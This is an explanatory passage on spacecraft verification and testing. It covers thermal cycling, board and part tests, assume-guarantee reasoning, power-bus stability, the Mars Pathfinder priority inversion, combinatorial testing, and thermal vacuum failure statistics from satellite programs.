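For cheaper missions that accept more risk, Welch recommends at least ten cycles, because below ten the curve is steep and the results are less certain. For important missions, he would go below 14 only with data from the same kind of hardware. If a team with such data still sees its units failing in cycles six to eight, it makes little sense to stop at eight.

### Can a board test replace tests of its parts?

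The same argument arises over the parts inside a unit. A receiver may contain hundreds of parts, and testing them all at once on their circuit boards is cheaper. *Guidelines for Verification Strategies to Minimize RISK Based On Mission Environment, -Application* (Gonzalez, Chen and colleagues, 2018) advises NASA projects on what they lose by testing parts this way.

The main loss is stress. When engineers test a part alone, they can run it at the highest temperature it can stand, so that a weak one fails within days instead of months or years. On a board, they have to stop when the hottest part reaches its limit, and the others stay cooler. Gonzalez and colleagues illustrate this with two real boards, on the assumption that no part may exceed 125 °C. They measure the speed of aging with an acceleration factor,

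$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right],$$

where $T_1$ is the normal operating temperature and $T_2$ the test temperature, both in kelvins, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The activation energy $E$ describes how strongly heat speeds up a given kind of failure, and they set it at 0.7 electronvolts. With normal operation at 30 °C, a part at 125 °C ages about 600 times as fast as usual, and a part at 71.6 °C only about 25 times as fast. The table shows what this means for a burn-in of 168 hours, or one week.

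| Setup | Hottest part | Coolest part | Aging of hottest part | Aging of coolest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 alone | 125 °C | 71.6 °C | 11.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Board 2 alone | 125 °C | 103.5 °C | 11.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Board 2 in a box with board 1 | 93.1 °C | 71.6 °C | 1.9 years | 0.5 years |

Board 2 does fairly well when tested alone. In the shared box, board 1 reaches its limit first, so neither board can be heated further. Engineers can't solve this by testing for longer. To age the coolest part on board 1 by 11.5 years, they would need almost 4,000 hours, or more than five months, and by then the hottest part would have aged by about 270 years and might well have worn out. These estimates are rough because they cover only one kind of failure and leave out the heat that passes between the boards, but the stress would still be unequal with other values.

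Faults in a part are also harder to detect once it is on a board. A test of a single transistor will show if it leaks slightly more current than it should, but the circuit around it may keep working until the leak gets much worse.

Radiation tests have a similar problem. A board may hold an old type of chip that radiation soon wears out, next to a modern processor that needs heavy exposure before its rare errors appear. Engineers usually test boards with protons, which can get through the chips' packaging, but only about one proton in 289,000 produces the kind of secondary ion that upsets a chip. If the old chip limits the test to ten billion protons per square centimeter, the processor receives about 35,000 of these ions per square centimeter, compared with ten million in a typical heavy-ion test of the processor alone.

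Tests of separate parts also can't find some faults, such as a bad solder joint between a part and the board or interference between two parts. Some parts hardly work without a board. Gonzalez and colleagues say a board test is often the only feasible one for radio-frequency devices, complex processors and some high-speed parts. Testing parts separately also requires more handling, which can damage them. For the receiver, a sensible plan might be to burn in ordinary parts separately and test the radio-frequency amplifier on its board.

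Under the military standard, board tests can also replace up to half of the unit's 14 cycles. For these tests to count, Welch explains, engineers have to test every board with the power on, over at least the temperature range of the unit test. The board with the fewest equivalent cycles determines the credit. If three boards went through the equivalent of three, seven and ten cycles, the unit gets credit for three.

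Welch says the limit of one half is a judgment and doesn't come from test data. The limit exists because a board test leaves out the connections between boards, the path that carries heat to the base plate, and any part bolted directly to the housing. With full credit, those items go through only seven cycles, which Welch estimates to be about 83 percent effective. He therefore wants engineers to assess them separately and, if they can't show that the items are robust, to include them in a board test or keep the unit cycles.

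### Equipment that takes the place of neighbors

A receiver can go through a thorough thermal chamber test while the equipment connected to it hides a fault. A laboratory power supply replaces the battery, a signal generator the antenna, and an ordinary computer the flight computer, so a pass applies only if the real parts behave like these substitutes.

Test equipment may give a unit support that the spacecraft will not. One instrument's power supply malfunctioned in orbit after its ground tests had shown no problem. During those tests, the test set had supplied backup power that the spacecraft would not provide. The test set had no meter to show that the instrument was drawing this current, so the engineers saw no sign of a problem. The instrument might also have passed further thermal cycles with the same test set.

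Test equipment can also cause a failure. In one thermal vacuum test, engineers used a cable that was not suitable for space. It set off a multipaction discharge that damaged the payload they were testing.

A simulator can also hide a mistake if the engineers who build it work from the same document as those who build the unit. Suppose the document gives the wrong order for the digits in a command. The receiver and the simulated flight computer will both use that order, so the command will work in the test. The test can expose the mistake only if the simulator's behavior is based on another source, such as recordings from the real flight computer or a working copy borrowed from its builders.

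Before they trust a pass, engineers can put a meter on every line between the test set and the unit, and explain any current that the design doesn't call for. They can unplug each connection that won't exist in flight and repeat the test. They can also replace the steady laboratory voltage with the dips and electrical noise they expect from the spacecraft's power system. But whoever predicts those dips may not know about a heater that another company is adding to the same circuit.

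## Why parts that pass alone can fail together

A receiver and a heater can each pass every test and still fail once they share a circuit, even if every test result was correct. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and connecting the units can change those conditions.

### The conditions behind a test result

Computer scientists deal with this problem through assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces to a 1985 paper by Pnueli. For each part, engineers write down an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its behavior that holds whenever the assumption does. They need the assumption because a part that connects to others is very unlikely to meet its specification in all surroundings, as *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) points out. For example, a receiver can't decode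 anything without power.

Suppose the receiver decodes every command as long as its supply stays between 22 and 34 volts, and the power system keeps the supply between 24 and 32 volts, even with the heater running. Then the receiver will decode every command on the spacecraft. For any two parts $M_1$ and $M_2$, the rule has two premises:

1. $M_1$ has the property $P$ in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption $A$.
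2. $M_2$ satisfies $A$.

If both premises are true, $M_1$ and $M_2$ together have $P$. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for programs that communicate with each other. Suppose the joined programs could violate $P$. $A$ allows everything $M_2$ can do, including whatever it did in that case. So $M_1$ could violate $P$ in surroundings that satisfy $A$, which contradicts premise 1.

Since the rule is valid, if the receiver fails on the spacecraft, at least one premise is false. Say the heater switches on and off 100 times a second, and the resulting voltage ripple leaks into the radio signal. The voltage stays between 24 and 32 volts, so premise 2 is true. But premise 1 is false, because the receiver needs a steady voltage as well as one in the right range. The engineers had tested it at 22, 28 and 34 volts, and all three results were correct. But the laboratory supply was always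 steady, so they didn't notice that steadiness mattered.

If a part has a finite number of states, an algorithm can work out the weakest assumption it needs. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), if the surroundings violate this assumption, the joined system will violate $P$. Nobody can list every state of a radio receiver, so its engineers have to judge which conditions matter. Even for software, people have traditionally written the assumptions by hand, which strongly limits the method's practical use, according to *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017). Engineers could avoid leaving anything out by using a complete description of $M_2$ as the assumption, but checking $M_1$ against that would mean checking the whole system.

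The rule also doesn't allow circular reasoning. Suppose the power system holds its voltage steady if the receiver draws a steady current, and the receiver draws a steady current if the voltage is steady. Both claims can be true while the voltage swings, because neither shows that the voltage or the current is steady. Units that affect each other create this kind of circularity.

### Two stable units that are unstable together

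Imagine two units that each recover from a disturbance by losing half of it at every time step. Alone, a disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon vanishes. Now engineers connect the units so that each also picks up 0.6 of the other's disturbance. If $x$ and $y$ are the two disturbances, their values after the next step are

$$x' = 0.5x + 0.6y, \qquad y' = 0.6x + 0.5y.$$

Adding the equations gives $x' + y' = 1.1(x + y)$, and subtracting them gives $x' - y' = -0.1(x - y)$. The pair therefore has two growth factors, 1.1 and −0.1. The difference between the disturbances soon disappears, but their sum grows by 10 percent per step. The table shows what happens when only the first unit is disturbed at the start.

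| Step | First unit, tested alone | First unit, connected | Second unit, connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

At step 1, the connected first unit looks just as it did in its own test. Its disturbance doesn't exceed the starting value until step 8, so a short test of the pair could also miss the problem if engineers checked only for that.

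To find out how much coupling is safe, let the first unit pick up a fraction $a$ of the second unit's disturbance, and the second a fraction $b$ of the first's. A growth factor $\lambda$ belongs to a disturbance that keeps its proportions and is simply multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\lambda x = 0.5x + ay, \qquad \lambda y = bx + 0.5y.$$

Moving the 0.5 terms to the left and multiplying the two equations gives $(\lambda - 0.5)^2 = ab$, so

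$$\lambda = 0.5 \pm \sqrt{ab}.$$

For positive couplings, the disturbance dies out only if the larger factor is below 1. This requires $ab$ to be below 0.25, but here it is 0.36.

Neither unit's engineers can check the limit alone, because it applies to the product of the two couplings. A coupling of 0.6 in one direction is safe if the coupling in the other is below about 0.42. If the second unit has no effect on the first, the product is zero and the disturbance eventually dies out, however strongly the first affects the second. The signs also matter. With couplings of 0.6 and −0.6, one unit counteracts the other, and the pair oscillates but settles because both growth factors have a size of $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.36}$, or about 0.78.

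Reasoning from assumptions and guarantees gives the same limit. If a unit receives a disturbance of at most $d$ at each step, its own disturbance can build up to at most $d + d/2 + d/4 + \dots = 2d$, and it passes on at most $0.6 \times 2d = 1.2d$. Each unit assumes that its neighbor sends at most $d$, but the neighbor can guarantee only $1.2d$, so the guarantee is too weak to support the assumption for any $d > 0$.

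A systems engineer could solve this by requiring every coupling to be below 0.5, which keeps the product of any two below 0.25. Each company could then test its own unit against that limit. However, the rule would also exclude some safe pairs, such as 0.6 and 0.3. A similar loop can form between AI agents that respond to each other's output, though their couplings would be much harder to measure.

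### A power supply and the units it feeds

Spacecraft engineers face this problem when they connect units to a shared power supply, or bus. Many units contain a converter that changes the bus voltage to the one their circuits need and draws constant power. If the bus voltage drops, the converter draws more current to make up for it. Since the current is $I = P/V$, a small change in voltage divided by the resulting change in current gives the incremental resistance

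$$\frac{dV}{dI} = -\frac{V^2}{P}.$$

At 28 volts and 100 watts, this is $-784/100 = -7.84$ ohms. When the voltage drops, an ordinary resistor draws less current, which helps the voltage recover, but the converter draws more, which pulls the voltage down further.

Whether this makes the bus oscillate depends on the supply. Consider one with an inductance $L$ of 100 microhenries, a resistance $R$ of 0.1 ohms in series with it, and a capacitance $C$ of 100 microfarads across the bus. On its own, the supply is stable because its resistance damps any ripple. Connecting a load with a negative resistance of size $r$ weakens the damping, and the bus remains stable only if

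$$\frac{R}{L} > \frac{1}{rC}.$$

With these values, $r$ must be above 10 ohms, so the supply can feed at most 78.4 watts of constant-power load. A 50-watt converter, at −15.7 ohms, is safe. Two of them together act as one 100-watt load, at −7.84 ohms, and the bus begins to oscillate. Engineers could test each converter alone on the real supply and see nothing wrong.

To check real hardware, engineers can measure impedance, which relates voltage ripple to current ripple at each frequency. Button and Brush (1992), in *Stability Testing and Analysis of a PMAD DC Test Bed*, describe a criterion from the power engineer R. D. Middlebrook:

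$$|Z_s| < |Z_i| \text{ at every frequency,}$$

where $Z_s$ is the output impedance of the supply and $Z_i$ the input impedance of the load. A voltage ripple of size 1 makes the load's current vary by $1/|Z_i|$, which in turn changes the supply voltage by $|Z_s|/|Z_i|$. If that ratio is always below 1, the ripple can't sustain itself. Like the limit of 0.5 on each coupling, the criterion is stricter than necessary, and some combinations that violate it are stable.

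A real converter's impedance can be much lower at some frequencies than the negative resistance from the formula, so comparing the supply with the formula's value isn't enough. Button and Brush measured one of the main converters for NASA's planned Space Station Freedom. At 6 kilowatts and 165 volts, the formula gives about −4.5 ohms, but the measured impedance fell to 0.45 ohms near 1.3 kilohertz. When they lowered the input voltage to 133 volts, the minimum dropped to 0.13 ohms. An engineer who relied on a correct measurement at 165 volts would overestimate the minimum at 133 volts more than threefold.

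NASA expected to connect hundreds of loads to the station over its life, and most were still undefined. Button and Brush considered it impossible to test every combination, so the designers had to limit what each load could do. The specification required a load converter's input impedance to be at least 6 decibels higher than the supply's output impedance (about twice as high) at all frequencies. Engineers can check this on a single converter before they know what else will be on the bus. But NASA was still examining whether the rule was too strict, since it made filters heavier and converters less efficient.

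A limit on each load must also account for the number of loads. If three identical converters each have twice the supply's impedance, their combined impedance is only two-thirds of the supply's, which violates Middlebrook's criterion.

Without such a limit, a project may have no basis for joining the parts. In *Spacecraft Power System Compatibility and Stability for the NASA EOS Satellite*, Sable, Cho and Lee (1992) found a potential stability problem because the satellite's payload had no clear input impedance specification. *Stability of large DC power systems using switching converters* describes how NASA and its contractors designed the later International Space Station for the stability of both the whole power system and the individual loads.

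### How Mars Pathfinder's tasks blocked one another

Parts can also interfere with each other because they take turns using the same resource. After NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on July 4, 1997, its computer began to reset itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explained the cause in a message included in Microsoft Research's *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

One processor ran all the spacecraft's tasks. When two were ready to run, the operating system chose the one with the higher priority, interrupting the other if necessary. These tasks were involved:

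| Priority | Task | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, apart from one operating-system task | Bus scheduler | Prepare the next exchange of data with the instruments and other devices, eight times a second |
| Third | Data distributor | Deliver the data from the latest exchange |
| Medium | Several other tasks | Run other spacecraft functions |
| Low | Weather task | Handle data from the weather instrument |

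The task for entry and landing had the second-highest priority and played no part in the fault.

Most tasks read their data from shared memory. The weather task received its data through a message channel, for which the operating system kept a list of channels that tasks were waiting on. A software lock protected the list, so that only one task could use it at a time. The resets happened as follows:

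1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, medium-priority tasks interrupted it.
3. The data distributor started and tried to send new weather data. It needed the lock, so it had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running. The weather task couldn't run, and therefore couldn't release the lock.
5. The bus scheduler started, found that the distributor hadn't finished, and reported an error that reset the computer.

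Engineers call this priority inversion because a high-priority task waits for unrelated medium-priority tasks. Normally, the weather task would release the lock quickly and the distributor would finish on time. The missing condition was that no other task should delay the weather task while it held a lock the distributor needed.

The standard remedy is priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and released the lock. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, had left this option off in the channel service to make the service faster. Reeves's team had used priority inheritance elsewhere in the software but missed this case.

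Turning the option on meant checking assumptions again, because the setting affected every similar lock created afterward. Wind River concluded that the service would still behave correctly as long as only one task waited on each channel, which was true on Pathfinder. Reeves's team also tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

The resets didn't destroy data already collected, but they postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. According to Reeves, the fault appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Before launch, the team had tested up to the highest data rates and the most science activity it expected, but Pathfinder exceeded both on Mars.

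The team had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it. They gave it a lower priority than the landing software, partly because the spacecraft could recover from a reset. After the resets on Mars, engineers repeated the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. A recording tool built into the software showed the order of events, and Reeves believed they could never have found the cause without such tools. In *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999), he said building a test environment to match the flight was much harder than developing the spacecraft.

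### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that engineers can't establish safety one part at a time. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she calls safety "a system property, not a component property", as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on the book. For example, a valve that opens whenever it receives a command is reliable, but whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe. An accident can therefore happen while every part works as specified, as probably happened to NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Leveson told the trade magazine Control that such accidents are becoming more common as systems become more complex and their parts more closely connected, but the magazine's report gives no figures to support this.

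*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, where a change in one part can spread quickly to others. He concluded that people shouldn't build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

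Dulac and colleagues accept that the two features are dangerous but think Perrow gave up too soon. The only engineering solution he had considered was redundancy, such as backup devices. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its connections. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake in time.

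The objection to Leveson's account is that whether a part "failed" depends on its specification. If Pathfinder's weather task had been required to release the lock within a millisecond under any load, it would have failed that requirement, and engineers could have called the reset a component failure. This is a fair point about the word "failed", but somebody would have had to notice that the distributor needed the same lock before writing that requirement.

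Improving individual parts can still help. If each of the two coupled units kept only 0.3 of its own disturbance per step instead of 0.5, with the same couplings of 0.6, the growth factors would be 0.9 and −0.3, and the pair would be stable. Engineers could make and test that improvement on each unit separately, but they would need to analyze the pair to know that 0.3 is low enough.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

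Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give evidence that most failures do not depend on elaborate combinations of events. If they did, tests of parts would catch few of them, and no practical test of the whole would catch many more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied 329 error reports from a large scientific data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and counted how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when set to high power for 20 minutes, for example, the count is two.

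They compared their results with earlier studies. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added two more data sets in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010). The table shows the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
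| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Goddard data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The last row comes from a study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers planted the errors. The errors in the other rows occurred naturally. One or two conditions were enough to cause between 53 and 97 percent of failures, depending on the row.

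Tests of parts can often catch a failure that depends on one condition, if they include the right input. But the studies counted conditions rather than parts, and two conditions may lie in the same unit or in different ones. The 93 percent for Goddard therefore doesn't mean that unit tests could have found 93 percent of the failures. A failure that depends on one condition can also escape if nobody tests that condition. Kuhn and colleagues put the loss of the Ariane 501 rocket in this category, because a higher horizontal velocity than on the previous model was enough to trigger it.

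The data may also leave out some of the most complex failures. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions behind the failure. Engineers may never be able to count the conditions behind a failure they can't reproduce, like Pathfinder's early resets.

### The number of combinations to test

If failures need only a few conditions, engineers don't have to test every combination of settings. They can choose tests so that every pair of settings occurs at least once. With three switches, four tests are enough instead of eight:

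| Test | Transmitter | Heater | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The saving grows quickly with the size of the system because each test covers many pairs. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, giving $10^{20}$ possible combinations. Covering every combination of values for each group of $t$ inputs takes at least $10^t$ tests, and in practice up to two or three times as many.

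| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests | Practical number |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 100 | 180, with one existing tool |
| Every combination of four values | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| Every combination of six values | 1,000,000 | perhaps 2 to 3 million |
| Every combination of all 20 values | $10^{20}$ | not feasible |

At one test per second, covering every combination of values for any four inputs would take less than six hours, while covering every combination for all the inputs would take about three trillion years. The number of tests needed to cover every combination of $t$ inputs grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, where $n$ is the total number of inputs and $v$ is the number of values each can take. Adding inputs therefore requires few extra tests, but raising $t$ by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly $v$. A spacecraft team that needs an hour for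 each test could manage 180 tests but not 20,000, so it would have to run most of the larger set on simulators or on separate pieces of software.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs or more. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) report that in tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, covering pairs found 88 percent of the bugs that affected the correctness of plans or the search for them, but only half of the engine interface bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that even testing all combinations of four to six does not guarantee finding every defect. Engineers also have to divide continuous inputs such as temperature into a few ranges, and they need to know the correct result of every test.

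Tests of small combinations can miss failures caused by a shared resource. The four tests in the table never switch on all three devices together. If each device drew 30 watts through a converter on the supply that can feed 78.4 watts, any two would be safe, but all three would make the bus oscillate. With 20 loads of 4.5 watts each, the bus would oscillate only when at least 18 were on, so even testing every combination of six loads could miss the failure. If engineers treat the total load as a separate input, the failure depends on that input alone, and one test at full load will expose it. They can do this only if they know that the loads share a resource whose total use matters.

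Timing is harder to cover. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their method may work less well for software that runs in real time or depends on sequences of events, and they mention Pathfinder as a complex failure of this kind. A test of pairs could have combined weather data collection with a heavy processor load, but the failure also required the tasks to interrupt each other at the wrong moment. If that happened at random about once in 18 hours, a one-hour test with the right settings would have had a 5 percent chance of catching it, and a 95 percent chance would have required about 54 hours of testing.

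## Joining the parts and testing the whole spacecraft

Engineers connect a spacecraft's units in stages and test after each stage, because a fault that depends on two units can't appear until those units are connected. Companies record what goes wrong from the first stage until launch. Their records show that many faults found this late were already present in a single unit, or came from the people and equipment doing the testing.

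### From the first connector to the last rehearsal

The order of work varies between projects, but it usually resembles the one in the table.

| Stage | What engineers can learn for the first time |
|---|---|
| Connecting each unit | Whether the unit and the spacecraft's wiring match electrically |
| Full performance test | Whether a command passes through all the real units and has the right effect |
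| Vibration or acoustic test | Whether the joined structure, wiring and units withstand launch together |
| Thermal vacuum test | Whether the spacecraft keeps its units at the right temperatures and works in a vacuum |
| Compatibility test with the ground system | Whether the control center and the spacecraft use the same commands and data formats |
| Mission simulation | Whether the operators can fly the mission with their actual procedures |

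Before technicians plug a receiver into the spacecraft, they measure the wiring on the spacecraft's side of the connector. They check that the supply voltage reaches the right pins and no others, and that nothing short-circuits the power to ground. Then they connect the receiver, switch it on, and check its current and signals. The people who built the receiver and those who built the wiring may have worked from different versions of the same drawing, and these are the first tests that can expose the mismatch.

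Adding units one at a time makes faults easier to trace. Twenty units form 190 pairs, and if engineers first switched them all on together, a fault could lie in any of those pairs. If a fault appears only when they add the twentieth unit, it probably involves one of that unit's 19 pairings. The new unit itself may not be defective, though. For example, if adding a second converter makes a power bus oscillate, replacing that converter with an identical one won't help.

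Once all the units are in place, engineers run the full performance test at room temperature. The results serve as a baseline, as they do for a single unit. Weigel and Warmkessel describe the usual sequence, in which engineers repeat a functional test after each environmental test. A changed reading may be a sign of damage even if it is still within its limits.

Each unit has already passed its own vibration test while bolted to a stiff fixture. When engineers shake the whole spacecraft, the vibration reaches each unit through the real structure, which weakens some frequencies and amplifies others. This test also strains the cables and brackets between units, which no unit test includes. Afterward, engineers can release the solar panels and antennas to check that they still unfold.

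The thermal vacuum test takes much longer. *Mission Assurance Implications of Space Vehicle (SV) Thermal Vacuum Retest* (Welch, Wright and Juranek, 2017) reports that four cycles commonly keep a large spacecraft in vacuum for more than 50 days. Engineers carry out the thermal balance test during the first cycle. They run full performance tests, hot and cold, in the first and last cycles, and shorter tests in between. They then compare the first and last results to see whether the stress has changed anything.

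Some projects save time by running the full test only in the last cycle. Welch advises against this because most anomalies appear in the first cycle if engineers look for them there. He says programs short of time and money are approving the shortcut anyway, and that more failures then appear in the final cycle, when the least time remains to deal with them.

Until this point, test equipment has usually taken the place of the ground station. In a compatibility test, engineers connect the spacecraft to the radio equipment and software that the operators will use in flight. If the control center's database has the wrong conversion factor for a temperature sensor, a healthy battery will appear to the operators to be overheating, even though the sensor and software work as intended. Projects can use a copy of the radio to run part of this test earlier, when a wrong format is easier to correct.

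In a mission simulation, the operators rehearse the launch, the first contact and various emergencies under the time limits they will face in flight. They may discover problems that no hardware test would reveal, such as a recovery procedure that takes ten minutes when the spacecraft is within range of the ground station for only eight minutes.

### What thermal vacuum tests found on 39 satellites

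The thermal vacuum test is long and expensive, so managers of a troubled project are tempted to drop it. In *Insight into the Value of System Level Thermal Vacuum Testing* (2001), Wright and Arnheim examined the failure records of 39 American government satellites to find out what would be lost without the test. The satellites came from five factories and were launched between 1983 and 1997. Wright and Arnheim counted mission-degrading failures. On the ground, these were faults that would have made the mission less reliable if the satellite had flown with them, such as the loss of a backup or operation outside a specified limit.

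Wright and Arnheim found an average of 4.1 such failures per satellite in the thermal vacuum sequence, which includes preparations in the chamber and the electrical tests right after. Every satellite had at least one, and half had four or more. They then asked whether an earlier test should have caught each failure, and called it an escape if so. For the remaining failures, they asked whether the thermal vacuum environment was needed to make them appear.

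| Kind of failure | Failures per satellite | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from an earlier test | 1.8 | 44% |
| Clearly needed thermal vacuum | 0.8 | 20% |
| Possibly needed thermal vacuum | 0.9 | 22% |
| Remainder, tied to the test setup | about 0.6 | about 15% |

The defects that earlier checks had missed included broken wires, splashes of solder on circuit boards and bent connector pins. Among the failures that clearly only showed up under environmental testing, defects in the thermal control subsystem were the most common.

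Wright and Arnheim concluded that if a project dropped the test, between 0.8 and 1.7 failures per satellite would reach orbit undetected. For a series of ten satellites, that means 8 to 17 failures, any of which might lose the mission a backup or worse. This is a strong argument for keeping the test, and it doesn't depend on the escapes, which another test could in principle have caught.

The first satellite in a series had 6.0 failures on average, compared with 3.7 for the others. Only seven satellites in the data were the first of their series, but a higher average is what one would expect if engineers find some design errors on the first copy and correct them for the rest.

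Satellites that had already gone through thermal cycling in air averaged 3.7 failures each in the vacuum test, compared with 4.8 for those that hadn't. Wright and Arnheim take this as a sign that the earlier cycling improves screening. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, given 25 satellites in one group and 14 in the other, and even that assumes failures occur independently. The groups may also have differed in other ways.

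### Did later satellites have fewer failures?

Welch reports that 40 military space vehicles from seven programs, tested between 2001 and 2017, had 130 mission-degrading failures in thermal vacuum testing, or 3.3 per vehicle. Forty-two percent of the failures were escapes.

The fall from 4.1 to 3.3 failures per satellite, about a fifth, may come from the way the failures were counted rather than from any improvement. Wright and Arnheim's figure includes 0.8 failures per satellite that engineers found while preparing the satellite in the chamber. Without those, it is 3.3, the same as Welch's. Welch counts only failures directly associated with the test conditions, so he may have left out the same kind of failure.

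The share of escapes, which are failures that an earlier test should have caught, hardly changed either. In both periods they made up more than two-fifths of the failures found in the whole-vehicle test, even though that test is mainly meant to demonstrate performance.

In the newer data, unlike the older, Welch found that failures did not become markedly rarer after any number of vehicles. Welch also found almost no difference between vehicles tested as new designs and those tested as copies. If most failures came from design errors, later copies should fail less often. The lack of a decline fits with workmanship errors and failed parts, which can occur on the tenth satellite as easily as on the first. Component and part failures top Welch's list of causes.

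Both sets of figures come from the Aerospace Corporation, which helps write the government's test requirements, so independent support would be useful. Welch and colleagues cite a Japanese study that found an average of 4.9 failures per spacecraft in the same test, so high counts aren't unique to American satellites.

### How to read a test effectiveness of 72 percent

Wright and Arnheim report that the thermal vacuum sequence was 72 percent effective, or 66 percent without the preparations. As in the unit tests, effectiveness is the share of the available failures that the test found. Engineers can calculate it only after later tests and the first weeks of flight have exposed the failures that the test missed.

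Wright and Arnheim don't show their calculation, but their other figures come close to the same result. Between the thermal vacuum test and shipment to the launch site, engineers found another 3.4 mission-degrading failures per satellite, and 47 percent of these, or about 1.6, were escapes. Then

$$\frac{4.1}{4.1 + 1.6} = 72\%.$$

Leaving out the 0.8 failures from the preparations gives 3.3/(3.3 + 1.6), or 67 percent, which is one percentage point above the reported figure. Rounding could explain the difference.

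This reconstruction contains two errors that work in opposite directions. Some of the 1.6 escapes may have been missed by other tests and had little to do with thermal vacuum, which would make 72 percent too low. The reconstruction also leaves out defects that appeared only in orbit. If there were half of one such defect per satellite, the effectiveness would fall to 4.1/6.2, or 66 percent. Any defect still hidden when counting stops is left out of the calculation, so a test can seem more effective than it is.

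The percentage also depends on how many easy defects are left for the test to find. Suppose earlier tests had caught all 1.8 escapes in the table and nothing else changed. The thermal vacuum test would then find 2.3 failures and miss 1.6, so its effectiveness would drop to 59 percent. The satellite would be no worse, and the project would have avoided some expensive repairs, but a manager who looked only at the percentage would think the test had deteriorated. Test effectiveness is therefore useful for comparing similar tests on similar hardware, but it is misleading as a measure of one test in a sequence that is changing.

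### Reports caused by people and test equipment

Wright and Arnheim excluded operator errors and faulty test equipment from their counts because they wanted to know about defects in satellites. Weigel and Warmkessel, at MIT, included both when they collected 23,124 discrepancy reports on 224 spacecraft, from the joining of bus and payload until the spacecraft left the factory. That is an average of 103 reports per spacecraft, so most must have concerned problems less serious than a mission-degrading failure.

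Weigel and Warmkessel calculated the percentages for each spacecraft and then averaged them, so that companies that report every minor problem would not dominate the results. The table shows the causes.

| Cause | Average share of a spacecraft's reports |
|---|---|
| Employee or operator | 27% |
| Design of the spacecraft or procedures | 25% |
| Test equipment | 17% |
| All others, including software, materials, false alarms and unknown causes | about 31% |

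People and test equipment together caused 44 percent of the reports. The category for people includes technicians bumping into an antenna or entering the wrong command, but it also includes poor workmanship and manufacturing errors, which are real defects in the spacecraft. The figures therefore don't show how many reports came from running the tests badly.

Engineers filed about 30 percent of the reports against test equipment, a larger share than they traced to it. The two shares can differ because a report names the item that misbehaved, and engineers may later find a different cause or nothing wrong. Spacecraft with a larger share of reports against test equipment also tended to have a larger share of false alarms, but the relationship was loose and explained about a quarter of the variation between spacecraft.

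These reports take time even when the spacecraft is healthy, because engineers have to investigate before they know that. Weigel and Warmkessel interviewed experts at two manufacturers and estimated that discrepancies of all kinds take nearly 13 person-years of work on an average commercial satellite and delay it by about 56 days. A team used to blaming the test equipment may also dismiss a real fault. Commercial satellite makers often use the same equipment for the next satellite, so a thorough repair could save several times the work it takes. Even so, about a quarter of the reports led to no lasting correction.

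Nearly two-thirds of the reports arose in ordinary room conditions, during assembly and functional tests. Thermal vacuum tests accounted for 33 percent of the reports on communications satellites and 15 percent on others. Vibration, acoustic, shock and acceleration tests together produced less than 3 percent. Weigel and Warmkessel suggest studying whether these tests are worth their cost.

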